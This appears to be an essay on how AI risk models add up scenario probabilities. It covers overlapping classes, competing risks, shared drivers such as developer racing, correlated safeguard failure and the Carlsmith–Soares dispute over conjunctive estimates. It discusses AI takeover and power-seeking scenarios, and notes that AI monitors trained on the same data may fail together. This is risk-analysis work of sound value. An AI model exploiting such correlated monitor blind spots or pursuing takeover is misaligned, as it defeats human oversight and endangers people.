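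What a category measures can change even when its contents don't. ANLI is a set of language puzzles that its creators chose because they fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured robustness against such tricks, but by 2024 its correlation with general capability was 81.5%. Models had improved so much that the same puzzles now tested general ability. As AI develops, a fixed list of safety measures could become outdated in the same way.

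Modellers can change a category's members and still compare its scores across years if they score at least one year twice, once with the old members and once with the new. In the earlier example, the old members of Misalignment Potential averaged 40 and the new ones 60. If both figures describe the same year, the 20-point gap comes from the change of members, and readers can discount it when reading the trend. Statistical offices do much the same when they change the basket of goods behind a price index.

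## Adding up scenarios that overlap

Adding up the categories' probabilities can give the wrong total even when every category is accurately named. If scenarios from two categories can both happen, or if one scenario belongs to both categories, the sum counts some futures twice.

For two classes A and B, the correct total is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If A has a probability of 40%, B has a probability of 50% and the chance of both is 20%, the sum of 90% includes that 20% twice. The chance of at least one is therefore 70%. With a third class C, the formula becomes

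P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

The single-class terms count a future in which all three classes occur three times, and the pair terms subtract it three times, so the last term adds it back once. Mathematicians call this rule *inclusion–exclusion*. It soon becomes laborious because n classes need 2ⁿ − 1 terms. Three classes need seven, and the nine scenario variants in the AI Transition Model would need 511.

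Modellers rarely know how much the classes overlap, but they can still put limits on the total probability. It is at least the probability of the most likely class and at most the sum of all the classes' probabilities, capped at 100%. The total equals the lower limit if the most likely class contains all the others, and the sum if no two classes overlap.

| Probabilities of the three classes | Sum | Total if independent | Possible range |
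|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 30% | 120% | 79% | 50% to 100% |
| 10%, 6%, 8% | 24% | 22.2% | 10% to 24% |

The independent total is 100% minus the chance that no catastrophe occurs. In the first row that chance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 79%. The sum of 120% is the average number of classes that occur, 1.2, rather than a probability. This is true however the classes are related.

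With independent classes, plain addition overstates the total by 41 percentage points in the first row and by 1.8 in the second. Halving every probability halves the sum but quarters the chance of a given pair of classes both occurring, so the error shrinks faster than the total. Addition is therefore a reasonable shortcut for rare, independent events, but not at the probabilities some forecasters give for AI catastrophe. Under Carlsmith's high estimates, for example, the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI alone is about 40%.

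Low probabilities are less reassuring if the overlap isn't a coincidence. Two unrelated disasters seldom happen together if both are rare, but a modeller can file a single disaster under two headings however rare it is. In either row, the sum could be 2.4 times the true total (120% instead of 50%, or 24% instead of 10%). The error is also harder to notice when the sum is 24%, because only a sum above 100% is obviously wrong.

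This error can also lead funders to overestimate the effect of a policy. If the classes in the first row are independent, a policy that eliminated the 50% class would lower the total from 79% to 58%, a fall of 21 points. A funder who relied on the sum would expect a fall of 50 points.

### When one catastrophe forestalls another

Some catastrophes can't both happen. In the version of Carlsmith's model that includes time, for example, an earlier disaster could prevent the AI catastrophe. Statisticians call such events *competing risks*. Whether their probabilities can simply be added depends on what each probability means.

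Suppose one catastrophe has a constant hazard of 2% a year and another has a hazard of 1%. A hazard h is the rate at which an event occurs while it is still possible, so the chance of the event over T years, if nothing else intervenes, is 1 − e^(−hT). Over 25 years, this gives 39.3% for the first catastrophe and 22.1% for the second, which sum to 61.5% before rounding. The chance of at least one catastrophe is actually 52.8%, because the combined hazard is 3% a year and 1 − e^(−0.75) = 0.528.

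The difference of 8.7 points consists of futures in which both catastrophes were on course to happen within 25 years. Only the earlier one can occur, but each separate probability includes the future in question. An analyst can avoid this by asking how likely each catastrophe is to happen first:

P(A happens first) = h_A / (h_A + h_B) × (1 − e^(−(h_A + h_B)T)).

This gives 35.2% and 17.6%, which do sum to 52.8%. An expert could reasonably read "How likely is an AI takeover by 2050?" either way, so if a survey's answers will be added up, the question should specify which meaning is intended.

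Neither meaning directly measures how much a policy would help. Eliminating the 2% hazard would reduce the total by 30.6 percentage points, from 52.8% to 22.1%. That is less than the 35.2% chance that this catastrophe comes first, because in some of the cases where it would have come first, the other catastrophe would still happen later.

The calculation assumes that the hazards are constant and don't influence each other, and that either catastrophe rules out the other. Extinction does rule out later catastrophes, but a catastrophic pandemic could still occur under a permanent dictatorship. A damaging but survivable AI accident could make a second disaster more likely, or less likely if it prompted safety measures.

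### Complete, finite and disjoint

Risk analysts have long known that scenario lists need rules if anyone is to add them up. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario class i has a description sᵢ, a probability pᵢ and an amount of damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

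R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

To display the risk, they order the classes by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst class. The resulting curve shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. For example, suppose three classes cause losses of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, with probabilities of 5%, 2% and 1%. The chance of losing at least $1 billion is 8%, the chance of losing at least $10 billion is 3%, and the chance of losing $100 billion is 1%.

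If the $100 billion event is listed twice, as "cyberattack" and as "infrastructure failure", every point on the curve rises by one percentage point and the estimated chance of the worst loss doubles. Kaplan and Garrick therefore specify in a footnote that the classes should be *disjoint*, meaning that no event belongs to more than one.

The list must also be finite and complete, although the possible courses of events are endless. Broad classes keep it finite, as when "pipe break" covers breaks of every kind and size. To make it complete, Kaplan and Garrick add a class called "other" for everything the analysts failed to think of. They were responding to critics of a large American study of reactor safety, who said they worried less about the scenarios on its list than about the missing ones.

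Analysts can estimate the probability of "other" from evidence, including the fact that no unlisted scenario has happened yet. Any that had happened would be on the list. As with mild and severe racing, each year without such an event makes a high rate less likely. This evidence is weak for advanced AI, because we have few years of experience with it and the systems keep changing.

Kaplan and Garrick also objected to reducing risk to one number, because this loses a lot of information. Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites their definition and describes risk by the full probability distribution of outcomes.

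Different methods can produce different lists of scenarios for the same problem, as Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) acknowledged in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*. They considered this harmless in practice but awkward for a definition of risk that includes the list itself, so they treated each list as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios that doesn't depend on the method.

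The method in the paper's title looks at one system from several perspectives, such as technical, organisational and legal ones. A failure caused by rushed testing could appear as a software fault from one perspective and as bad management from another. Using several perspectives helps people find risks, because an engineer and a lawyer will probably notice different things. But the resulting lists overlap, so analysts have to merge the duplicates before adding the lists up.

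Overlap can help estimate how many scenarios a search has missed. If two teams working separately find 20 and 15 scenarios, with 10 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. This suggests that its 15 scenarios are about half of all there are. That would make the total about 30, of which the two teams have found 25. The true number is probably higher, since obscure scenarios are hard for both teams to find.

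In *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) found that their field had no consensus on what it means for a set of scenarios to be comprehensive. In *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (2019), they suggested treating a set as comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect the verdict on whether the system is safe.

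The same standard applies to overlap. If the classes have probabilities of 10%, 6% and 8%, and "other" has a probability of at most 3%, the total is between 10% and 27%. A regulator can approve if the limit is 30%, or refuse if it is 8%, without studying the overlaps. If the limit is 15%, the decision depends on the overlaps, so someone has to estimate them.

### One event in three AI scenario classes

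The AI Transition Model's three scenario classes are AI takeover, human-caused catastrophe and long-term lock-in. Suppose a government uses an AI system to crush its opponents at home and abroad, but the system has goals nobody intended. It gradually takes control of the government's decisions and keeps the resulting regime in place permanently. This is a takeover because an AI system ends up in control, a human-caused catastrophe because a government's misuse of AI started it, and a lock-in because nobody can reverse it.

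Such overlaps are hard to avoid because these classes are based on different criteria. "Takeover" is about who ends up in control, "human-caused" is about who is responsible, and "lock-in" is about whether the situation can change. All three criteria are relevant to most large catastrophes, so one catastrophe can easily fit two or three classes.

Suppose takeover has a probability of 10%, human-caused catastrophe 6% and lock-in 8%, and that the scenario above accounts for 3 percentage points of each. If nothing else overlaps, the total is 24 − 9 + 3 = 18%. The simple sum of 24% is too high by a third. The formula for independent classes gives 22.2%, which removes less than a third of the error, because it corrects only for separate events that happen to coincide, and here a single event belongs to all three classes.

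A modeller can make the classes disjoint by assigning the shared scenario to only one of them. If it counts only as takeover, the three classes have probabilities of 10%, 3% and 5%. If it counts only as human-caused catastrophe, they have 7%, 6% and 5%. Both sets correctly sum to 18%, but "the probability of AI takeover" is 10% in one and 7% in the other. Anyone who quotes the figure for a single class therefore needs to know which class includes the shared scenario.

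### Ord's one in six

The most widely quoted total for existential risk comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
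| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord put the total risk at 1 in 6, or 16.7%, and considered asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers too unlikely to affect it. The rows above add up to 19.0%, about 1 in 5.3. Treating them as independent gives 17.8%, about 1 in 5.6. Rounded to whole numbers, the plain sum would be 1 in 5 and the independent total 1 in 6, so Ord's figure fits the assumption of independence better. But he also rounded the rows, so we can't tell from the arithmetic how he reached the total.

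The choice of method matters much less here than the uncertainty in the estimates. Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, questioned whether even that range was wide enough. If every row were three times higher, the sum would be 57% and the total assuming independence would be 47%, so the gap between the two methods would grow from about 1 percentage point to about 10.

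Deciding what each row contains is harder. The same commentary lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that "unaligned AI" might cover, including systems that pursue their own goals, systems that faithfully serve a malicious user, and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect. Ord concentrated on an AI system seizing control, but also mentioned deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as "other threats".

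If misuse of AI belongs to none of the rows in Ord's table, the table is incomplete and the total is too low. If the AI row includes it, a dictator who used AI to make a tyranny permanent could be counted both there and under "other human-made risks", which covers dystopian scenarios. A nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system could belong to either the AI row or the nuclear war row. Ord may well have avoided double counting, but a reader who replaces one of his numbers with their own can't be sure of avoiding it.

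Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, from about four years after the book, treats one such case more clearly. It explains that language models were making it easier for malicious people to learn how to engineer pathogens. Ord discussed this under pandemics and described it as speeding up the existing spread of biotechnology. Keeping it in one row avoids double counting, but the AI row then leaves out some of the risk to which AI contributes.

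Ord also judged that nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen. Neither change would affect the total much. Even if the nuclear estimate rose tenfold, to 1 in 100, the total would increase by less than one percentage point.

Great-power war overlaps with the table's rows in another way. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord thought such wars effectively pose more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, so most of the risk presumably comes from great-power war making other catastrophes more likely. Adding it as a ninth row would then count that risk twice.

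### Can SaferAI's nine scenarios be summed?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites Kaplan and Garrick for its first step, dividing a field of risk into distinct scenarios. SaferAI describes its nine scenarios as representative and calculates a separate total of expected economic damage per year for each.

Expected damage is easier to add than the probability of a catastrophe. If two different attacks happen in the same year, both do damage, and neither prevents the other. So expected losses of $10 million and $20 million add up to $30 million, even if the attacks tend to occur together. The sum is wrong only if it includes the same damage twice.

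That could happen with two of the nine scenarios, one about brokers who break into networks and sell the access, and another about criminals who buy stolen credentials and use them to steal data. If the damage in the broker scenario includes what the buyers do later, the same theft could be counted in both. An analyst would need to check how each scenario defines its losses before adding them. SaferAI guards against double counting within a single scenario. For example, it sometimes doesn't model evading defences as a separate step if the success rates of other steps already reflect it.

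A sum of the nine scenarios would also leave out many kinds of attack. SaferAI sorts attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and targets into four types, which makes 20 pairs. The nine scenarios cover only five of these pairs, and none involves transport or emergency services. Some of the missing pairs matter little, because SaferAI excluded combinations it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. But it also removed scenarios that closely resembled others on the list, even though such attacks also do damage.

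To estimate damage across the whole field, an analyst would have to know how many similar scenarios each of the nine represents and multiply its expected loss by that number. Suppose one scenario has an expected loss of $10 million and represents four of about that size, including itself, while another has an expected loss of $50 million and represents only itself. The plain sum is $60 million, but the weighted total is $90 million.

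When choosing scenarios, SaferAI favoured attacks that have been common in the past and kept only those where it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The average increase in damage across the nine scenarios is therefore probably higher than the average across all cyberattacks, and weighting the scenarios would not correct for this.

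## One factor that feeds several aggregates

A modeller can also count an influence more than once, even if no event appears twice in the total. For example, fiercer racing between AI developers could shorten safety tests, weaken regulation and leave less time to protect models from theft. Linking racing to all three aggregates may be correct, but it is a mistake to then add or multiply them as if they were independent. Racing is a *shared driver*, a factor that influences several aggregates or several steps of a model, and the result depends on how it changes them together.

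### Effective weights in an index

Suppose an index I is a weighted sum of aggregates A₁ to Aₙ. Each aggregate depends partly on a shared driver z and partly on other things, eₖ:

I = Σ wₖAₖ, where Aₖ = λₖz + eₖ.

The loading λₖ is the number of points by which aggregate k rises when the driver rises by one. Substituting the second formula into the first gives

I = (Σ wₖλₖ) z + Σ wₖeₖ.

The driver's *effective weight* is therefore Σ wₖλₖ, the weight of each aggregate it enters times its loading in that aggregate, summed over those aggregates. If the driver has a loading of 0.5 in each of three aggregates, and each aggregate has a weight of 0.2, its effective weight is 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. A modeller who thought it entered only one aggregate would expect 0.10.

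As a driver enters more aggregates, its share of the index's variance grows faster than its effective weight. Suppose the index has five aggregates with a weight of 0.2 each, the driver and every aggregate have a variance of 1, and the aggregates are otherwise uncorrelated. The driver then explains 5% of the index's variance if it enters one aggregate and about 35% if it enters three.

An effective weight of 0.30 can be correct. If racing does harm through three separate channels, it deserves more weight than a factor that acts through only one. But if an expert hears that a company rushed a release and lowers its scores for testing, governance and transparency, when the rush affected only testing, the same news is counted three times. To tell these cases apart, a modeller has to estimate how much the outcome itself would change if the driver rose by one point, and compare that with the effective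 weight.

### Stated weights and actual importance

Statisticians have measured how far an index's stated weights differ from the influence its components really have. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied six *composite indicators*, which are indices that combine several measurements of countries or universities. For an index y and a component xᵢ, they define importance as

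Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

Sᵢ is the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if the component were the same everywhere. If the relation between the component and the index is linear, Sᵢ is the square of their correlation.

They illustrate the problem with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three scores have equal variance but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, publications have an importance of 0.23 and the other two have 0.66 each. A lecturer could fairly complain that research hardly counts. Unequal variances have a similar effect. If the three scores are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications have an importance of 0.78 and the other two have 0.016 each.

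Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, applied the same measure to three more indices. The table shows some results from both studies, with importance rescaled to add up to 100% within each index.

| Index and component | Stated weight | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index 2009: income per person | 33% | 26% |
| Human Development Index 2009: life expectancy | 33% | 25% |
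| Human Development Index 2009: adult literacy | 22% | 24% |
| Human Development Index 2009: school enrolment | 11% | 25% |
| Resource Governance Index: reporting practices | 40% | 30% |
| Resource Governance Index: safeguards and quality controls | 20% | 28% |
| Good Country Index: culture | 14% | 24% |
| Good Country Index: international peace and security | 14% | 2% |

In the United Nations' Human Development Index, income had three times the stated weight of school enrolment, but the two were almost equally important. Countries with high incomes also tend to have high enrolment, long lives and widespread literacy, so any one of the four components ranks them in much the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic".

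They also summarise each index in one figure. They divide each component's weight and importance by those of the component with the largest weight, and record the largest gap between the two ratios. For the 2009 Human Development Index the gap is 0.63, because enrolment has a third of income's weight but 96% of its importance. The gaps are 0.36 and 0.42 for two university rankings and 0.34 for an index of African governance.

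The worst result was 0.91, for the Sustainable Society Index. Two of its components had equal weights, but one was about ten times as important as the other because some components rose where others fell. The best result was 0.07, for the 2010 edition of the Human Development Index, because its three components had similar variances and correlations. That edition had changed from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, but an arithmetic mean would have been just as balanced.

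An index's developers can try to correct the weights, but strong correlations between components often make this impossible. In the Resource Governance Index, which rates how 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining, reporting practices are meant to be twice as important as each of the other three components. Becker and colleagues found that this required weights of 0.12, 1.30, −0.46 and 0.05. With the negative weight, better safeguards would lower a country's score, which would be hard to defend. When they allowed only positive weights, reporting practices received nearly all the weight but still fell short of their target importance. In an index of how well land retains water, the five components were only weakly correlated, and weights between 0.10 and 0.29 could make them equally important.

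An analyst can also measure how much of a component's importance comes from its correlation with the others. The analyst first predicts the component from all the other components, then measures how much of the index's variance is explained by what the prediction misses. This is the uncorrelated part of the component's importance, and subtracting it from the total gives the correlated part. In the Resource Governance Index, the correlated part was larger than the uncorrelated part for all four components. That is a reason to look for a shared driver, although components can also be correlated because one causes another.

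A developer could reply that variance is the wrong measure of importance. The weights in an average correctly show how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, whatever the correlations. Measuring importance by variance also gives no importance to a component that is equally bad everywhere. If every AI company got the same failing score in a safety index's domain on extreme risks, that domain would not affect the ranking, but it would matter a great deal to anyone concerned about those risks.

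Importance in this sense is also a poor guide to interventions, although Paruolo and colleagues suggest that it can help a country decide which components to improve. If a country raised only its school enrolment, each extra point of enrolment would add just 0.11 points to its 2009 index score. The score would rise as much as enrolment's high importance suggests only if income, health and literacy rose too.

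The measure is hard to apply to AI because it needs many cases to compare. The Future of Life Institute's safety index covers nine companies, too few for reliable correlations between domains. A model of global risk describes only one world, so its maker would have to simulate thousands of possible worlds and calculate the importance of each aggregate across them. If the simulation drew every leaf factor independently, it would omit any real correlations between them, and the weights would look more meaningful than they are.

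### When safeguards fail together

With probabilities, a shared driver changes the total even if every separate estimate is correct. Suppose racing between developers is intense with probability 50%. Each of two safeguards then fails with probability 40%, and otherwise with probability 10%. Once the intensity of racing is known, a failure of one safeguard says nothing about the other. Each safeguard on its own fails with probability

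0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%.

If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail with probability 0.25² = 6.25%. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 8.5%.

A failure of the first safeguard is evidence that racing is intense. It raises the probability of intense racing from 50% to 80%, so the probability that the second safeguard also fails rises from 25% to 34%. The probability that both fail is 25% times 34%, which is again 8.5%.

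| Event | Correct probability | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two safeguards fail | 8.5% | 6.25% |
| At least one of two fails | 41.5% | 43.75% |
| All of five fail | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| At least one of five fails | 66.6% | 76.3% |

Ignoring the driver therefore makes it look too unlikely that all the safeguards fail and too likely that at least one does. The first error matters if the safeguards are successive layers against one catastrophe, which happens only if they all fail. With five layers, assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of about five. If each safeguard instead blocks a different route to catastrophe, a single failure is enough, and assuming independence overstates the risk.

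With two safeguards, the probability that both fail exceeds what it would be if the failures were independent by exactly their *covariance*, a measure of how far they occur together. The probability that at least one fails is lower by the same amount, which here is 2.25 percentage points. This correction is separate from the one for overlapping scenario classes. An analyst who subtracts every overlap can still get the wrong total if they assumed independence when estimating the size of the overlaps.

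Both errors change direction if the driver helps one safeguard and harms the other. Suppose intense racing makes developers test less but guard their secrets better. Under intense racing, testing fails with probability 40% and security with probability 10%, and otherwise these probabilities are swapped. Each still fails a quarter of the time, but both fail with a probability of only 4%, and at least one fails with a probability of 46%. To correct a total, the modeller therefore needs to know the direction and strength of each link, as well as which aggregates share a factor.

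The shared driver also affects what is worth funding. If the safeguards failed independently, adding a sixth would cut the probability of total failure to a quarter of its previous value. In the example, a sixth would cut it only to about 40% of that value, because if the first five had all failed, racing would almost certainly be intense. A treaty that halved the probability of intense racing would halve the probability of total failure, but a model that treated the safeguards separately might show only a small improvement to each.

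### Common-cause failure in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because reactors depend on backup equipment. A plant with four pumps is much safer than a plant with one if the pumps fail for unrelated reasons, but a design fault, a bad repair or a flood could disable all four. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. They look for components that share features such as design, installation, maintenance or surroundings, and analyse those components as a group.

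The simplest method splits each component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable the whole group, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. The probability that all n components fail is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability 1% and β is 10%. A shared cause then disables both pumps with probability 0.1%, and each pump fails on its own with probability 0.9%, so both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.108%. Assuming independence would give 0.01%, about eleven times too low. Adding two more pumps hardly helps, because all four still fail with probability of about 0.1%, whereas assuming independence would give one in 100 million.

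PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of the manual for a reliability program, calls this the most basic model of its kind and describes a version that leaves out the separate failures, so the result is βQ. For the two pumps, this lowers the answer only slightly, from 0.108% to 0.1%.

The beta-factor model can greatly overestimate the chance that all safeguards fail when a shared cause weakens them without disabling them, as racing does in the example above. If β is chosen so that the model gives the correct 8.5% for two safeguards, the model puts the probability that all five fail at about 4%, roughly eight times the correct 0.51%, because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. Nuclear analysts often use more detailed models, with separate parameters for failures of two, three or more components.

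They can also estimate those parameters from records of past equipment failures. Nobody has comparable records for safeguards against an AI catastrophe, so any value of β would be a judgement. The method may still help find weak points. Two AI monitors may well miss the same warning signs if developers trained them on the same data, and a modeller who asks what the monitors have in common will notice this even without estimating β. The calculation also shows how small β must be before backups deserve much trust. For the two pumps, even a β of 1% doubles the probability of joint failure compared with independent failures.

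### The dispute over multiplying premises

Critics of chain models for AI risk have made a similar complaint about premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the *multiple stage fallacy*, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and gets a very small product. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes Yudkowsky's main objection that people must multiply conditional probabilities, so when they consider a late stage they have to imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened.

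Yudkowsky's example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump roughly a 50% chance of surviving each. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the last stages using his original view of Trump. If Trump had survived the early stages, that would have shown this view was wrong, so his chances in the later ones should have been well above 50%.

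Trump's victory doesn't prove that Silver made this mistake, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the mechanism is sound, and the safeguards example works the same way. For five safeguards, the correct conditional probabilities of failure are about 25%, 34%, 38%, 40% and 40%. Someone who used 25% each time would calculate a 0.10% chance that all five fail, instead of 0.51%.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, objects to the direction of the argument. An argument is *conjunctive* if its conclusion needs all of several conditions to hold, and *disjunctive* if any one of them is enough. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) gives a probability above 90% that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, leads to ruin within our lifetimes. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and humanity survives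 only if a long list of things goes right, so he considers survival conjunctive and ruin disjunctive.

His list has three parts. First, the state of the world must allow AI to make things better. For example, governments must not obstruct a group that could do this, and a leading organisation must have enough time. Second, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. Third, the organisation that builds AGI must be able to tell real solutions from false ones under pressure, recognise warning signs and avoid leaking the technology.

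Soares anticipates the objection that he commits the same fallacy in reverse, since he too seems to multiply many small probabilities. He accepts that his requirements for survival are correlated because they depend on humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He writes that no matter how many further problems he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

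Suppose, for example, humanity has a 10% chance of being competent enough to meet each requirement with probability 90%. Otherwise, it meets each with probability 20%. The overall chance of meeting any one requirement is then 27%. Multiplying that figure across ten requirements gives about a one in 500,000 chance of meeting them all, but the correct chance is 3.5%, almost all of it from the competent case.

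titotal, a commenter on Soares's post, pointed out that the list leaves out a premise Soares takes for granted, that an early AI system with bad goals would defeat humanity. If people could contain such a system, survival would not depend on meeting every requirement. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, and cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook the human tradition of Go after about three days of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint, not a proof. It is weaker evidence than that about takeover, because Go has fixed rules and the program could practise without opposition from the rest of the world.

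### What Carlsmith's reviewers found

Carlsmith's chain of six premises is an obvious target for these objections. He defends it on the grounds that his probabilities are already conditional, so the product is valid however strongly the premises depend on one another. But whether the numbers take the earlier premises into account depends on how well the estimator can imagine each successive situation.

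Carlsmith published invited reviewers' comments on his report in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities for the separate premises multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have expected something closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the number of premises might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument does need all of them. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible and said he was thinking about how to address it. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, also thought the product of his own probabilities was too low, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy.

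Garfinkel's two figures differ by a factor of about five, but small errors in the premises could produce this gap. Six premises at 40% each multiply to 0.4%, and six at 52% multiply to 2%. Few people can tell a 40% chance from a 52% chance in a situation nobody has ever seen. The gap doesn't show which figure was better, because the direct guess could also be wrong. Garfinkel might have settled on a couple of per cent because it sounded reasonable.

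When 21 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of prediction, later reviewed the report, they had to say in a survey whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given for the whole event, and in which direction. The question mentions two possible sources of bias. Forecasters may not take full account of the earlier premises, or they may avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100% even when these are justified.

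Commenters on the reviews page also disagreed about an extreme result, the philosopher David Thorstad's overall probability of 0.00002%. One took it as a sign of poor calibration. Another replied that very low probabilities are sometimes correct, but thought that some of those in the reviews were not. Such a small product could come from an error repeated at every step or from a firm belief that one of the steps will not happen, and the separate probabilities help readers tell which.

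### Which objections survive

Multiplying the probabilities of correlated premises gives the wrong answer if the probabilities are unconditional, but not if each is conditional on the premises before it. Carlsmith's estimate uses conditional probabilities, so the objection that his premises are correlated applies only to the extent that he failed to condition properly. An example can help show how large that error is likely to be.

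Suppose society has an even chance of being competent or incompetent at handling dangerous AI. Carlsmith's fourth premise, that power-seeking systems cause large-scale damage, has a probability of 40% if society is competent and 90% if it is incompetent. His fifth premise is that this damage grows into permanent disempowerment. If the damage occurs, the fifth premise has a probability of 20% in the competent case and 50% in the incompetent one. Overall, the fourth premise then has a probability of 65%, as in Carlsmith's report, and the fifth has a probability of 41% given the fourth, close to his 40%.

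A forecaster who forgot to condition would average 20% and 50% to get 35% for the fifth premise. With Carlsmith's figures for the other four premises, the overall estimate would be 4.5% instead of 5.2%. The 20% and 50% are invented, and a driver that affected more premises could cause a larger error. But ignoring a single link of this strength would not make a high risk look negligible.

Conditioning does not remove the separate problem of reluctance to give extreme probabilities. A commenter on the reviews noted that anyone can add near-certain conditions to an argument, such as the universe not being destroyed first. If a forecaster is too modest to go above 99% for any of them, ten such conditions lower the total by about 10%. Carlsmith's premises are not trivial additions of this kind, and even raising his second premise from 80% to 95% would only increase the product from 5.1% to 6.1%.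 The same reluctance would bias a list like Soares's in the opposite direction, towards ruin, if some of its requirements were almost certain to be met.

The objection that other routes exist also survives, because a product covers only the route it describes. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises hold) + P(catastrophe by any other route).

Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes outside his six premises. A critic who thinks this is too little should describe the missing routes and estimate them. Soares's list has the corresponding gap, since humanity might survive without meeting every requirement on it. He acknowledges part of this, noting for example that a very good technical solution might make good coordination unnecessary.

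Conjunctive and disjunctive forms give the same answer if the probabilities are right. If a list of conditions for catastrophe and a list of conditions for survival both describe the same event completely, the two products must add up to 100%. When a forecaster's figures don't, at least one list is incomplete or contains bad estimates, and averaging the two totals would not reveal which. So the claim that ruin is disjunctive cannot settle the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares. They disagree about the world, mainly about how likely people are to notice dangerous systems and correct their mistakes once some earlier protections have failed.

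## How the choice of categories changes the probabilities people give

The categories in a risk model also influence the probabilities people give. Two experts with the same evidence may give different totals if one's form lists three kinds of catastrophe and the other's lists six. This can happen even if the categories don't overlap, so correcting for double counting doesn't remove the bias.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

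In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start, the same type of diagram that Barrett and Baum later drew for AI. The students estimated how many of every 100 delays came from the problems in each branch. The full tree had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Two pruned versions each left out three of the named branches. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

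The figures in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), *Facts vs. Fears*, show that people who saw a pruned tree moved only a small part of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", when they should have moved all of it.

| Cause of failure | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
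| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if consistent with the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The three branches missing from the first pruned tree had a combined share of 39% in the full tree. "All other problems" rose by only 6 points, about a sixth of the missing share, and most of the rest went to the battery and the fuel system. With the second pruned tree, people moved a little over a quarter of the missing share to "All other problems".

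The experimenters repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. The probability given to "all other problems" should have risen from 6% with the full tree to 44% with the pruned one, but it reached only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%. The groups were small, though. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

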